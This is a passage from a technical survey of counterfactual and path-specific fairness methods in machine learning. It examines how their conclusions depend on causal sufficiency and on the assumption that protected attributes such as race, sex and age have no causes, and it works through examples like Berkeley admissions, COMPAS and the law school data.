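| About 0.61 | 8.0 |
| −1 (ranks reversed) | 12.6 |

His alternative, which he calls a counterfactual model, has two parts. The first is the causal graph and the distribution of each variable given its parents. The second is, for each variable, a joint distribution over the values it would take under every setting of its parents. De Lara proves that any Markovian structural causal model can be rewritten in this form without changing its counterfactuals, and that any model in this form corresponds to a Markovian structural causal model.

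He puts all the outcomes on a common scale to make the second part easier to specify. In the law school example, the analyst uses the data to convert scores within each racial group to a standard normal scale, where 33 becomes 1 for a black student. She then chooses how strongly a person's standard scores in the two worlds are correlated, and converts the counterpart's standard score back to the white students' scale. Only the conversions have to match the data, so she can try different correlations without re-estimating anything and report whether a predictor's fairness depends on the correlation.

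The analyst must choose couplings that respect the causal graph, so she specifies them one variable at a time, in the order of the arrows. The couplings must also be consistent with one another. With three racial groups, for instance, she can't assume that ranks reverse between every pair, because reversing them between the first and second groups and again between the second and third preserves them between the first and third. Rank preservation can hold across any number of groups.

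De Lara complains that most work on counterfactual fairness adopts a fixed form of equation, often additive noise, without discussing what it implies for individuals. He cites Zuo and colleagues and Alvarez and Ruggieri among his examples, and credits Kusner and colleagues and Russell and colleagues with addressing the issue. His framework doesn't show which coupling is right, and he accepts that practitioners may all keep choosing rank preservation. But under his framework the lender's analyst would have to write down a correlation of −1 between a person's incomes in the two groups, and a regulator could ask her to defend it.

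## How fairness frameworks use the assumptions

Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness without assuming either causal sufficiency or ancestral closure. Here, as before, ancestral closure means that no feature in X is a direct cause of A. Their definition starts from a complete causal model, which may contain dependent noise terms or a protected attribute with measured causes. The assumptions matter once an analyst must build such a model from data, and different frameworks rely on different parts of them.

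### Training a counterfactually fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues' learning algorithm takes the causal model as an input. For each person in the training data, it draws possible values of the noise terms from their distribution given that person's record. It then trains a predictor of Y on those values and on any features that A doesn't affect. The algorithm doesn't check the model, which Kusner and colleagues treat as a separate job. They describe the parts of a model that can't be tested with any data as conjectures, open to revision when someone measures a previously hidden variable.

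The algorithm would work with dependent noise terms if the model described the dependence correctly. But Kusner and colleagues assume in their applications that the hidden variables are independent of A. In the law school model, knowledge has the same distribution for every race and sex. They make a similar assumption in a model of 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, where race and a hidden factor labelled "criminality" affect whether officers search or arrest the person they stop. Officers arrested 12.1% of the white men and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. Since the hidden factor has the same distribution in every group, the model has to attribute the gap to race. If officers in some precincts make more arrests per stop, and the precincts differ in racial make-up, part of the gap comes from the precinct. Kusner and colleagues say they don't claim this model has a solid theoretical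 basis.

Kusner and colleagues also assume that nothing confounds A and Y, and remark in brackets that one would expect this of demographic attributes. They use this assumption to respond to a known conflict between fairness standards. When groups differ in their outcomes, a predictor generally can't both detect positive cases equally well and make equally reliable positive predictions in every group. They reply that, without confounding, the difference in outcomes must be an effect of A, so a fair predictor shouldn't aim to reproduce Y. This reply would fail if a hidden common cause of A and Y produced the whole difference, because A would then have no effect on Y to remove.

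Russell and colleagues address uncertainty about the model by training one predictor against several candidate models. They generate each person's counterfactual records and penalise differences between the predictions for those records and the prediction for the person's actual record. In the earlier example of religion and region, suppose that one candidate model includes the hidden region and puts the effect of religion at 1 point, while a second assumes independent noise and puts it at 2.2. With the compromise predictor X − 1.6A, changing A from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 0.6 under the first model and raises it by 0.6 under the second. Among predictors of the form cX − dA, only a constant is exactly fair under both.

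The approach requires neither causal sufficiency nor ancestral closure, but it protects people only if one of the candidate models is close to the truth. If every candidate assumes that the noise terms for religion and the score are independent, they will all give an average effect of 2.2, and their agreement will not be evidence that this value is correct.

### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of A on a prediction, while path-specific fairness counts only the effects along paths from A to the outcome that the analyst decides are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, argue that the path-specific approach matches the law. They cite a US appeals court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion and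 everything else been equal. For a woman, this means asking whether the employer would have done the same had she been a man with the qualifications she actually has.

The Berkeley admissions case gives a simple graph. Sex A affects the choice of department D, both affect admission Y, and the analyst treats only the direct arrow from A to Y as unfair. With ancestral closure, the equations are

A = U_A

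D = g(A, U_D)

Y = f(A, D, U_Y)

To isolate the direct arrow, we give A two values at once. The applicant chooses a department as someone with A = a would, and the admissions committee treats her as someone with A = a'. The decision is then f(a', g(a, U_D), U_Y). If the noise terms are mutually independent, its distribution follows from the data:

| Probability of decision y | Why it equals the line above |
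|---|---|
| P(f(a', g(a, U_D), U_Y) = y) | |
| Σ_d P(g(a, U_D) = d and f(a', d, U_Y) = y) | Adding up over departments d |
| Σ_d P(g(a, U_D) = d) · P(f(a', d, U_Y) = y) | U_D is independent of U_Y |
| Σ_d P(D = d given A = a) · P(Y = y given A = a', D = d) | U_A is independent of U_D, and U_Y is independent of U_A and U_D together |

In shorter notation, the last line is

Σ_d P(y | a', d) · P(d | a)

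Every term in it is a proportion that an analyst can count, provided that some people with A = a' applied to each department.

Suppose that 80% of men apply to department 1, which admits 60% of its applicants, and 20% apply to department 2, which admits 20%. Women apply the other way round. The university then admits

men: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

women: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

To find the direct effect, we keep the women's choice of departments and use each department's admission rate for men. Since each department admits men and women at the same rate, the result is again 28%. By this formula, the direct effect is zero and the choice of department accounts for the whole 24-point gap. Whether that path is fair is a moral question. Kusner and colleagues would accept it if the choice is under the applicant's control.

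### A hidden cause of department and admission

Now suppose that half of the men and half of the women are well prepared in mathematics, but nobody has recorded which ones. Preparation affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The table shows 1,000 applicants of each sex.

| | Applicants | Admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, department 1, well prepared | 500 | 360 | 72% |
| Men, department 1, less prepared | 300 | 120 | 40% |
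| Men, department 2, less prepared | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Women, department 1, well prepared | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Women, department 2, well prepared | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Women, department 2, less prepared | 500 | 40 | 8% |

An analyst who doesn't know about preparation sees the same data as before. Department 1 admits 60% of men (480 of 800) and 60% of women (120 of 200). Department 2 admits 20% of men (40 of 200) and 20% of women (160 of 800). But the committees are discriminating, because being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of admission by 12 points whatever her department and preparation. For example, Department 1 admits 72% of well-prepared men and 60% of well-prepared women. If the committees had treated the women as men, they would have admitted 40% of them instead of 28%.

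The formula misses this because U_D and U_Y both contain preparation, so they are no longer independent. The formula uses the men in department 2 to estimate how the women there would have fared as men, but none of those men is well prepared, while three-eighths of the women are. The total effect of sex is still 24 points, because preparation is equally common among men and women. The hidden cause only prevents the analyst from dividing the total correctly between the two paths.

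An experiment could avoid the problem because researchers would not need to know about preparation. If they changed the sex stated on copies of the women's applications, the committees would admit 40% of the copies. Nabi and Shpitser describe a well-known study of this kind, in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under names that sounded white or African-American.

The formula also works if a prediction computed from sex and department alone replaces Y. Preparation can then affect the prediction only through the choice of department, so the analyst needs to assume only that nothing hidden affects both sex and department.

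### Which hidden causes matter

Fawkes and colleagues write that results of this kind generally rely on independent noise. Some of these results need less than full independence. For example, Nabi and Shpitser analysed the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of 48,842 people, using a graph with two hidden common causes. One affects marital status and income, and the other affects education and a group of job characteristics. Nabi and Shpitser wanted to remove the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status, but allow its effects through education and work.

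The data still determine the combined unfair effect under this graph. Marital status and income share a hidden cause, but the calculation uses the same value of A for both. The same is true of education and the job characteristics. In the Berkeley example, the calculation uses a for department and a' for admission, so a hidden cause of both would affect whether the data determine the effect.

When the data don't determine the unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the hidden cause or a good proxy for it. If that isn't possible, an analyst can look for a larger set of paths whose combined effect the data do determine, but this limits the unfair effect only if the effects along all those paths have the same sign. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until a formula applies, calling it "redefining success" because fairness in the altered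 model doesn't guarantee fairness in the real world.

### Measured causes of the protected attribute

Nabi and Shpitser don't require ancestral closure. They allow a set of measured variables C to affect A, and assume that within each level of C there is no hidden confounding. Writing M for the variable on the permitted path, which was department in the Berkeley example, they obtain the average direct effect as

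Σ_c Σ_m [E(Y | a, m, c) − E(Y | a', m, c)] · P(m | a', c) · P(c)

Here the analyst does the Berkeley calculation separately for each value of C and then averages over the population.

They use an invented case to show why a measured cause matters. The protected attribute in the case is a criminal conviction, which some US states protect in hiring. Half of the applicants are men, and 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction.

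| Share hired | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| Everyone, as observed | 5.95% | 5.15% |
| Everyone, if convictions were assigned at random | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Within each sex, the employer strongly prefers people without a conviction, but the observed overall rates for people with and without one are almost the same. This is because the employer also prefers men, and nearly everyone with a conviction is a man, so the two preferences almost cancel out. Demographic parity would nearly hold despite heavy discrimination. Ancestral closure fails because sex affects convictions and isn't the protected attribute, but adjusting for sex still gives the correct effect of a conviction.

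The adjustment can't correct for unmeasured causes. Nabi and Shpitser treat sex as free of this problem because it is "randomized at conception". In an analysis of reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, they also estimated the effect of race as though it had been assigned at random. They treated the path through prior convictions as fair and found that the direct effect of race multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They then trained a predictor that kept this figure between 0.95 and 1.05. Its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 67.8% for the unconstrained predictor and 64.0% for one that left out race.

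The modest loss of accuracy doesn't depend on the causal assumptions, but the figure of 1.3 does. The graph for this analysis has no hidden cause that affects both a defendant's past convictions and the chance of another arrest. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood, for example, could increase both.

### Correcting the prediction for one person

Nabi and Shpitser's predictor averages over the variables that it has to adjust, so it ignores part of what the file contains about the individual. Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) draws attention to this loss. Its main linear example has two variables between A and Y. The analyst regards the direct path and every path that starts with A → M as unfair, and the path A → L → Y as fair. With all the coefficients set to 1 and the other variables left out, the equations are

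M = A + U_M

L = A + M + U_L

Y = A + M + L + U_Y

Take a person with A = 1, U_M = 2 and U_L = 1, and set U_Y to its average of zero.

| | Actual | A set to 0 on unfair paths only | A set to 0 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Y | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The path-specific value of 6 keeps the one point that A contributes through L alone. Counterfactual fairness would remove that too.

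The calculation uses the values of U_M and U_L from the person's own record, so it needs the equations, whereas the Berkeley formula needs only proportions. Chiappa's example satisfies both assumptions by construction, because A is a Bernoulli variable with no causes in the model and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed. If a hidden cause affected both M and Y, regression would generally give the wrong coefficients, and everyone's correction would be wrong.

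*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests a method closer to the original definition. An analyst infers latent variables from features that are fair along the relevant paths, then trains any predictor on them. This avoids correcting the outcome, but inferring the latent variables still requires a model of how they produce the features.

### When the graph is only partly known

All these methods start from a causal graph. Zuo and colleagues study what an analyst can do when she has to learn the graph from data. Under Lemma 1, she can use any feature that isn't a descendant of A, so she needs to know only which features descend from A, not every arrow in the graph.

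Algorithms that learn graphs look for patterns of independence, and several graphs can produce the same pattern. Suppose that A is related to X and X to Z, and that A and Z are related but become independent once we hold X fixed. Three graphs fit:

| Graph | Descendants of A among the features |
|---|---|
| A → X → Z | X and Z |
| A ← X → Z | None |
| A ← X ← Z | None |

Without further knowledge, X and Z may or may not be descendants of A. If A is a root node, no arrow can point into it, which leaves only A → X → Z. The graph A → X ← Z also has no arrow into A, but it would make A and Z unrelated, contrary to the data.

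Zuo and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works in graphs of any size. Their proof starts with a path from A to some feature B along which every arrow could point forwards, and shortens it wherever a direct link allows variables to be skipped. Since A is a root node, the first arrow points away from A. The next arrow must also point forwards, because a backward arrow would make a collider between two variables with no direct link, which the algorithm would already have detected. The same argument applies to each later arrow, so B is a descendant of A in every graph that fits. Arrows elsewhere may remain unsettled, but every feature is either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not one.

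Zuo and colleagues applied this to 395 secondary school students, with sex as the protected attribute and average mathematics grade as the outcome. In their graph, the descendants of sex were study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. The fair predictor, which used only the other features, had a root-mean-square error of 3.509, compared with 3.490 for one that used everything. The fair predictor's measured unfairness was necessarily zero, because they generated the counterfactual students from the same graph they had used to choose its features.

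Zuo and colleagues state both assumptions explicitly. They exclude hidden confounders and selection because the learning algorithms don't work well with them, and they add the root node assumption separately. For cases without the root node assumption, they offer a cautious predictor, which uses only features that are non-descendants of A in every graph that fits, and a more accurate one that also uses possible descendants of A. In simulations with ten variables, changing A altered the more accurate predictor's output by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.288 for a predictor that used every feature. The cautious predictor's output didn't change when the algorithm started from the correct set of graphs. When the algorithm had to learn the graphs from simulated data, the average change was 0.079, even though the simulated noise was independent, so satisfying the assumptions doesn't guarantee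 fairness in a finite sample.

A mistaken root node assumption can do little harm. If region affects religion and the analyst has measured both, the assumption may reverse the arrow between them, so that region looks like a descendant of religion. The predictor then leaves out region, which may make it less accurate but doesn't make it unfair with respect to religion. If the data already show that the arrow points into religion, the procedure for adding background knowledge stops and reports a failure.

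Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, also leave out descendants of A, but for a different purpose. They want to allocate a public benefit so that it does as much good as possible, without letting anyone gain more than a set amount from belonging to a privileged group. In one example, a housing subsidy raises a minority resident's income over ten years by $100,000 and a majority resident's by $150,000. A $40,000 limit on this advantage would rule out giving the subsidy to the majority resident.

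An analyst who leaves out the descendants of A needs an equation only for the outcome. This approach assumes that she can block any confounding between A and Y, either by experiment or by adjusting for measured variables. Measured causes of A are acceptable, but a hidden cause could make the advantage look larger than it is, and the limit would then exclude people for no good reason.

### Testing decisions for discrimination

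Counterfactual situation testing, the method of Alvarez and Ruggieri, looks for discrimination in decisions that a classifier has already made. For a woman who complains about a rejected loan, it works as follows:

1. Use a causal model to compute the salary and account balance she would have had as a man.
2. Find the k women whose records are most similar to her actual record.
3. Find the k men whose records are most similar to her counterfactual record.
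4. Subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's. A positive difference is possible evidence of discrimination.

Ordinary situation testing uses the applicant's actual record in both searches. In the law school data, with an invented admission rule and k = 15, it found 33 possible cases of discrimination against non-white applicants, and the counterfactual version found 256. For discrimination against women, the two methods found 77 and 78 possible cases. Such similar counts would be expected if sex has little effect on grades and entrance scores, because a woman's counterfactual record would then be almost the same as her actual one. The extra cases for race depend on the causal model's estimate of how much race affects grades and scores.

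Alvarez and Ruggieri assume causal sufficiency, an acyclic graph, and noise that adds to the effect of a variable's causes. When they generate the counterfactual records, they also use a model in which A has no causes.

The example of religion and region shows how the test can go wrong. Suppose a school admits everyone who scores above 6.5, and an applicant with A = 0 scores 5. Her correct counterpart scores 6, so the school rejects people like her in both groups and the difference is zero. A linear model with independent noise gives her counterpart a score of 7.2. The school admits everyone with a score near that, so the test reports a difference of 100 percentage points.

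Alvarez and Ruggieri attach a confidence interval to each difference, but the interval doesn't account for this kind of error. Its width depends on k and on how much the decisions vary within each of the two sets of neighbours. Here the decisions within each set are identical, so the interval has zero width. In their loan experiment, one complainant's interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. They generated the data for that experiment and knew the true model, which is unknown for real applicants.

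Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, list unconfoundedness among the assumptions of a test for trained models. They change or remove the protected attribute in the model's input, leave the other features as they are, and measure how much the distribution of predictions shifts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model passes if the shift is below a tolerance chosen in advance.

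A hidden cause of A can't distort the comparison because the analyst changes the input herself. But the test also omits A's effects on the other features. The insurer who prices policies by car colour alone would pass because race isn't an input, even though that predictor isn't counterfactually fair. The assumption is easy to satisfy here because the test is narrower than counterfactual fairness.

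### The frameworks compared

The table leaves out transport-based matching, which needs relative exogeneity for the reasons given earlier.

| Framework | Causal sufficiency | Ancestral closure | If sufficiency fails | If closure fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of counterfactual fairness (Kusner and colleagues) | Not needed | Not needed | The definition still applies | Predictors may use measured causes of A |
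| Training a fair predictor (Kusner and colleagues) | Not needed if the model is correct; their applications assume hidden variables independent of A | Not needed | The model can mistake a hidden cause's influence for an effect of A | The model must include the measured cause |
| Training against several models (Russell and colleagues) | Depends on the candidate models | Depends on the candidate models | All the candidates may share the same error | All the candidates may omit the same cause |
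| Path-specific effects (Nabi and Shpitser) | Needed in part, and stated | Not needed | The formula can divide the effect wrongly between paths | The analyst must adjust for the measured cause |
| Path-specific correction for individuals (*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*) | Built into the linear example | Built into the linear example | Regression can give the wrong coefficients | A needs an equation that includes its causes |
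| Partly known graphs (Zuo and colleagues) | Assumed, and stated | Optional, as the assumption that A is a root node | The algorithm may learn the wrong graph | Some features may be only possible descendants |
| Limits on privilege (*Causal Interventions for Fairness*) | Needed only for A and Y, and stated | Not needed | The estimated advantage can be too large or too small | The analyst must adjust for the measured cause |
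| Counterfactual situation testing (Alvarez and Ruggieri) | Assumed, with a warning | Assumed when generating counterfactuals | The test can compare a complainant with the wrong people | The model must include the measured cause |
| Changing the model's input (Fu and colleagues) | Unconfoundedness stated | Not needed | No distortion, because the analyst sets the input | No distortion, for the same reason |

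## Whether protected attributes have causes

Researchers who assume ancestral closure usually defend it by pointing to the nature of protected attributes. De Lara and colleagues write that gender, race and age have no observable causes, and Zuo and colleagues say that a protected attribute is often a root node in real datasets. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, think it unlikely that sex or race has any earlier cause. But they also write that race, unlike biological sex, "is not random but depends on many ancestral factors".

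Both statements can be true if the first concerns only causes within a person's own life. People cannot change their parents' race, but an attribute that nobody can change may still have causes, and parents' race is a cause of a child's race.

A dataset can also meet the closure condition just because it has few columns. The law school data have no column for parents' race, so they satisfy closure as De Lara and colleagues define it, but parents' race may still be a hidden common cause, like the unmeasured region in the earlier example. We therefore have to ask what causes an attribute and whether those causes also affect the outcome other than through the attribute.

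### The attributes in one law

The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics. The table covers all of them except gender reassignment and sexual orientation, whose causes are harder to establish. The entries are based on general knowledge and don't indicate how strong each cause is.

| Attribute | Possible causes | Another route from the causes to exam results or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Close to random at birth, apart from sex selection by parents | Sex selection is more common in some places, and places differ in schools and wages |
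| Age | Date of birth, and whatever determines when someone records the age | Wealth affects when people apply for a mortgage, and also their other finances |
| Race | Parents' race; for nationality, also residence and income | Parents' race affects the family's wealth and neighbourhood |
| Religion or belief | Parents' religion, place of origin, social class | Place and class affect schooling and job prospects |
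| Disability | Accidents, illness, dangerous work, poverty; some conditions are present from birth | Work and poverty affect income directly |
| Marriage and civil partnership | Age, sex, religion, income | Age and sex affect pay |
| Pregnancy and maternity | Sex, age, partnership, career plans | Age and career plans affect pay |

Sex at birth comes closest to having no cause that matters, because a family's income and schooling have almost no influence on whether it has a boy or a girl. Sex selection is the main exception. Plečko and Bareinboim cite research showing that China's one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas, shifted the sex ratio towards males. Where a family lives can then affect both a child's sex and schooling.

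The resulting error is usually small. Suppose half of a country's children live in a region with 115 boys for every 100 girls, and the other half live where the ratio is the usual 105 to 100. Children in the first region score 10 points higher, for reasons unrelated to sex. About 51.1% of the boys and 48.8% of the girls then live in the first region, so region contributes about 0.2 points to the gap between boys and girls.

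This argument covers sex at birth, but not everything people call gender. Binkyte and colleagues distinguish biological sex from social gender, which they say, like race, is not randomised at birth.

Adult circumstances can affect the age recorded in a dataset, even though they can't change a date of birth, because datasets often record age at an event. For example, if savings allow some people to apply for a mortgage at 28 and others only at 38, savings are a cause of the recorded age. An analyst who treats age as protected but savings as an ordinary feature then violates closure.

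Religion and belief have obvious causes that also affect outcomes, such as place of origin. Binkyte and colleagues use political belief as their main example. In their graph, wealthier job applicants tend to be more conservative and more likely to have attended reputable institutions, so employers hire more conservatives even if they ignore politics. Comparing hiring rates would make this look like discrimination against liberals.

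The Act defines disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on a person's daily activities, which covers a bricklayer's damaged back as well as a condition present from birth. Fawkes and colleagues hold that many disabilities have no cause, which may be true of some genetic conditions. But occupation, which the Adult dataset records, can cause a back injury and also determines pay. An analyst who treated disability as the protected attribute and occupation as a feature would have to distinguish each person's job before the injury from their job after it.

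Marriage and income present the same difficulty. A secure income may make people more likely to marry, and marriage may affect how much they work. Marriage also affects how the Adult dataset records income. *Capuchin* (2019), which describes a method for repairing biased databases, notes that the dataset gives household income for married people. Someone who marries a high earner can therefore move into the high-income category without a pay rise.

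Even race, as the Act defines it, has some ordinary causes. The definition includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. People can change their nationality by living in a country for long enough and paying the fees, so residence and income can both be causes of nationality.

### Age, race and sex in two datasets

The claim that protected attributes have no causes can be tested when a dataset contains several of them. If race, age and sex are all root nodes with independent noise terms, they must be independent of one another. Plečko and Bareinboim tested race against age and race against sex in the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, and sex against age and sex against race in the Adult dataset. They rejected independence in all four cases, with p-values below 0.001.

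These results rule out any model of either dataset in which all three attributes are root nodes with independent noise. The associations may still be small, because in a dataset as big as Adult, with 48,842 people, a very small difference produces a low p-value. For example, if those people were split evenly into two groups and about half of everyone had some trait, a difference of 1.5 percentage points between the groups in how common the trait was would give p < 0.001.

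Other work gives a better idea of how much the associations matter. According to *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022), age is one of the two attributes most strongly correlated with race in COMPAS, and one of the two most strongly correlated with sex in German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) estimates how the associations affect the risk of reoffending in COMPAS by comparing the actual share of white defendants at high risk with the share that would be at high risk if all the defendants were white but kept their own age and sex. The actual share is 2.6 percentage points lower, with age accounting for 2.2 points and sex for 0.4.

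Age has also confused the public argument about COMPAS. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) shows that, because the Black and white defendants differ in age, a simple model based on age would appear unfair to Black defendants by the error rates that the news organisation ProPublica used to criticise COMPAS.

Such associations have three possible explanations: one attribute affects the other, a hidden cause affects both, or the process that selects people into the data links them. Each explanation has different consequences for closure and independent noise.

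Race could affect age in the COMPAS data, although *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* rules out causation in either direction. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* also assumes that no protected attribute directly affects another, but it allows for hidden common causes. The relevant age is a defendant's age when the courts deal with the case. If police arrest young Black men for conduct that they overlook in young white men, race lowers the age at which some people enter the records. Age would then be an effect of race, just as the entrance score is in the law school model. Closure and independent noise could both still hold, but the 2.2 points would be part of the effect of race, and a fair predictor couldn't use age without correcting it.

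The same reasoning weakens the argument that prior offences can't cause age because age comes first. A person's date of birth comes before any offence, but their age at arrest is determined after their prior offences. If police watch people with a record more closely and arrest them again sooner, prior offences lower the age at arrest.

Race and age could plausibly have a hidden common cause. Immigration, for example, can bring many young adults from one part of the world into a country. A family's migration history then affects its members' race and ages, as well as their languages and schooling. If nobody has recorded that history, the noise terms are dependent. A hidden cause of a strong association between race and sex is much harder to think of, because roughly half of the babies in every racial group are girls. Even a large difference between regions in sex selection would probably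 have little effect on that association.

Selection can link attributes that are unrelated in the population, and it is the most likely explanation for the association between race and sex. COMPAS includes only people who came before the courts. According to Fawkes and colleagues, Adult includes only people with positive working hours and yearly earnings above $100. This filter can link race and sex because women's employment can differ between racial groups. *Capuchin* reports that Adult contains more married men than married women, which is a further sign of selection. The census data come from 1994, when every legal marriage in the United States was between a man and a woman, so a large surplus of married men must come from how people entered the data. Excluding people without paid work would produce such a surplus, because it removes more wives than husbands.

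The four tests don't show how much each explanation contributes, and Plečko and Bareinboim note that neither dataset measures the possible confounders. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) therefore connects race to age and sex with a bidirected arrow in its COMPAS graph, and describes the link as possibly non-causal. This is more cautious than leaving the arrow out, but the graph still excludes any effect of race on recorded age.

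### Race and the family a child is born into

Race is the hardest case because its main cause, parents' race, also affects much of a child's later life. Discrimination against the parents can lower their wages and limit where they live, so parents' race may have caused the family's schooling, wealth or neighbourhood at birth. The child's own race can't have caused these, since they were in place before the child was born.

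A model that includes only the child's race leaves all of this out. Adding parents' race to the protected attributes, as Kusner and colleagues suggest, brings part of it into the model. Fawkes and colleagues object that parents' race is associated with the same features one generation earlier. A mother's race is correlated with the wealth and schooling of the family she was born into, so the noise terms are still dependent. Adding grandparents' race leads to the same problem, and Fawkes and colleagues ask when, if ever, an analyst would be satisfied.

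How strong this objection is depends on how quickly the effects of past discrimination fade. Suppose that, when a child is born, families in one racial group have $80,000 less wealth on average than families in another. In the first scenario, discrimination costs each generation of the poorer group $40,000, and half of the previous generation's gap carries over. In the second, discrimination costs each generation only $8,000, but nine-tenths of the gap carries over. In both scenarios, the gap stays at $80,000 from one generation to the next. The table shows how much of the gap remains if an intervention changes the race of every family member whose race is in the model.

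| Generations whose race is in the model | Gap left if half carries over | Gap left if nine-tenths carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Child | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Child and parents | $40,000 | $72,000 |
| Child, parents and grandparents | $20,000 | $64,800 |
| Child, parents, grandparents and great-grandparents | $10,000 | $58,320 |

The races in the model did not cause the remaining association between race and wealth, so ignorability fails in every row. In the first scenario, an analyst could reasonably stop after a few generations and accept a small error. In the second, going back to the great-grandparents still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

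These figures would also be hard to estimate. If nearly all children have the same race as their parents, few families provide evidence about the effect of changing only one generation's race. And few datasets used to study fairness contain information about grandparents.

Treating parents' race as unprotected, as Silva would allow, doesn't solve the problem, because parents' race affects family wealth either way.

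### What changing someone's race could mean

How much of the $80,000 counts as an effect of race depends partly on what race is. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) describes three positions. Essentialists regard race as a biological inheritance shared by people from one part of the world and visible in traits such as skin colour. Racial sceptics hold that biology supports no such division and that races therefore don't exist. Constructivists also reject the biological account but hold that races exist as social groups created by history and unequal power.

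Fawkes and colleagues connect these positions to whether the noise terms are independent. For an essentialist, a child's race and her family's wealth at her birth are separate facts. Her race did not cause the wealth, but the two are associated, so the noise terms are not independent.

For a constructivist, unequal resources are part of what race is, and Fawkes and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual should perhaps change them too. Imagining the child as a member of the richer group would then include giving her family the extra $80,000. This makes family wealth part of A, which removes the association between A and the noise. But the question is now what would have happened if she had been born into a typical family of another race. An analyst who asks this can't also treat family wealth as a separate feature that race may or may not affect. Fawkes and colleagues doubt that a counterfactual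 about race has a clear meaning on this view.

In 2016, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of components such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can study some of these components separately even though nobody can change a person's race as a whole.

An artificial example shows why the choice of component matters. Suppose people belong to group 1 if they have at least two of three traits: a certain appearance, a certain dialect and a home in a certain neighbourhood. A woman in group 0 has only the home. Changing either her appearance or her dialect would put her in group 1, but the first change would raise her earnings by $5,000 and the second by only $1,000. Setting group membership A to 1 could mean either change. The example also violates closure if neighbourhood is among the features, because neighbourhood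 helps to determine A.

Binkyte and colleagues describe a similar problem for gender. If employers discriminate only against women with a certain level of "femininity", being a woman has no single effect on hiring.

Some critics argue that neither race nor any meaningful aspect of it can be a cause, because race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all. Silva calls this argument an "old favorite zombie" and leaves the detailed reply to other work, including a discussion of obesity, which is also a composite. Losing weight through exercise may affect health differently from losing it through illness, but nobody infers that body weight has no effects. Silva also quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's remark that many of the statisticians who deny that race or sex can be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying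 that race affects test scores. That interest is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

Silva is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. But an analyst who picks one component still has to ask what causes it. Children inherit their skin colour from the same parents who give them their first home and neighbourhood, so skin colour is no more independent of family wealth than race is.

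Kusner and colleagues suggest that researchers can intervene on how others perceive someone's race, as in the experiment with identical résumés. Such an experiment gives the intervention a clear meaning, and assigning the names at random makes the noise terms independent. Data from past decisions lack this random assignment. A loan officer may have guessed an applicant's race from her name, her clothes and her address. Her address is then a cause of her perceived race, so closure is harder to defend for perceived race than for race at birth.

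Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no universally agreed perception of race, so researchers must first say which conception they are using. They also argue that counterfactual fairness may require essentialism. If races don't exist, as sceptics hold, a model has no races to vary. If race is socially constructed, they say, its reality is tied to the fight against injustice, and a model can't vary it separately. The argument about constructivism is the weaker of the two, because if social treatment creates racial groups, it still seems intelligible to ask how people would have treated a child if they had classified her differently at birth. Kasirzadeh and Smart write only that essentialism is "perhaps" the remaining option. Their practical advice that modellers state and justify their conception of race doesn't depend on the argument about essentialism.

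Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a different objection in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), which Silva's reply doesn't answer. Causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one can change or remove one causal link without altering the rest of the model. In the Berkeley admissions graph, this implies that one could remove the influence of sex on the choice of department without changing what sex means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question this because, if expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what makes sex a social category, removing those expectations changes the category itself. The choice of department would then partly constitute sex, and the model would be wrong to treat it as a separate effect.

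Closure and independent noise both presuppose that A and the features are distinct. If one partly constitutes the other, they are associated by definition, like a student's overall average and final-year average. A graph could satisfy closure because it has no arrow from department to sex, but that would not show how the two are really connected. Kasirzadeh and Smart write that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest detecting discrimination may require a different kind of diagram, which represents constitution instead of causation.

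The objection is weaker if A is sex as recorded on a birth certificate. A midwife records a baby's sex many years before the child chooses a university department, so the record and the choice are clearly distinct, and one can ask how the first affects the second. The objection is stronger if A is the social position to which employers and admissions committees respond. That position is often what matters in a discrimination case, and it is also where the comparison with a coin toss is least convincing.

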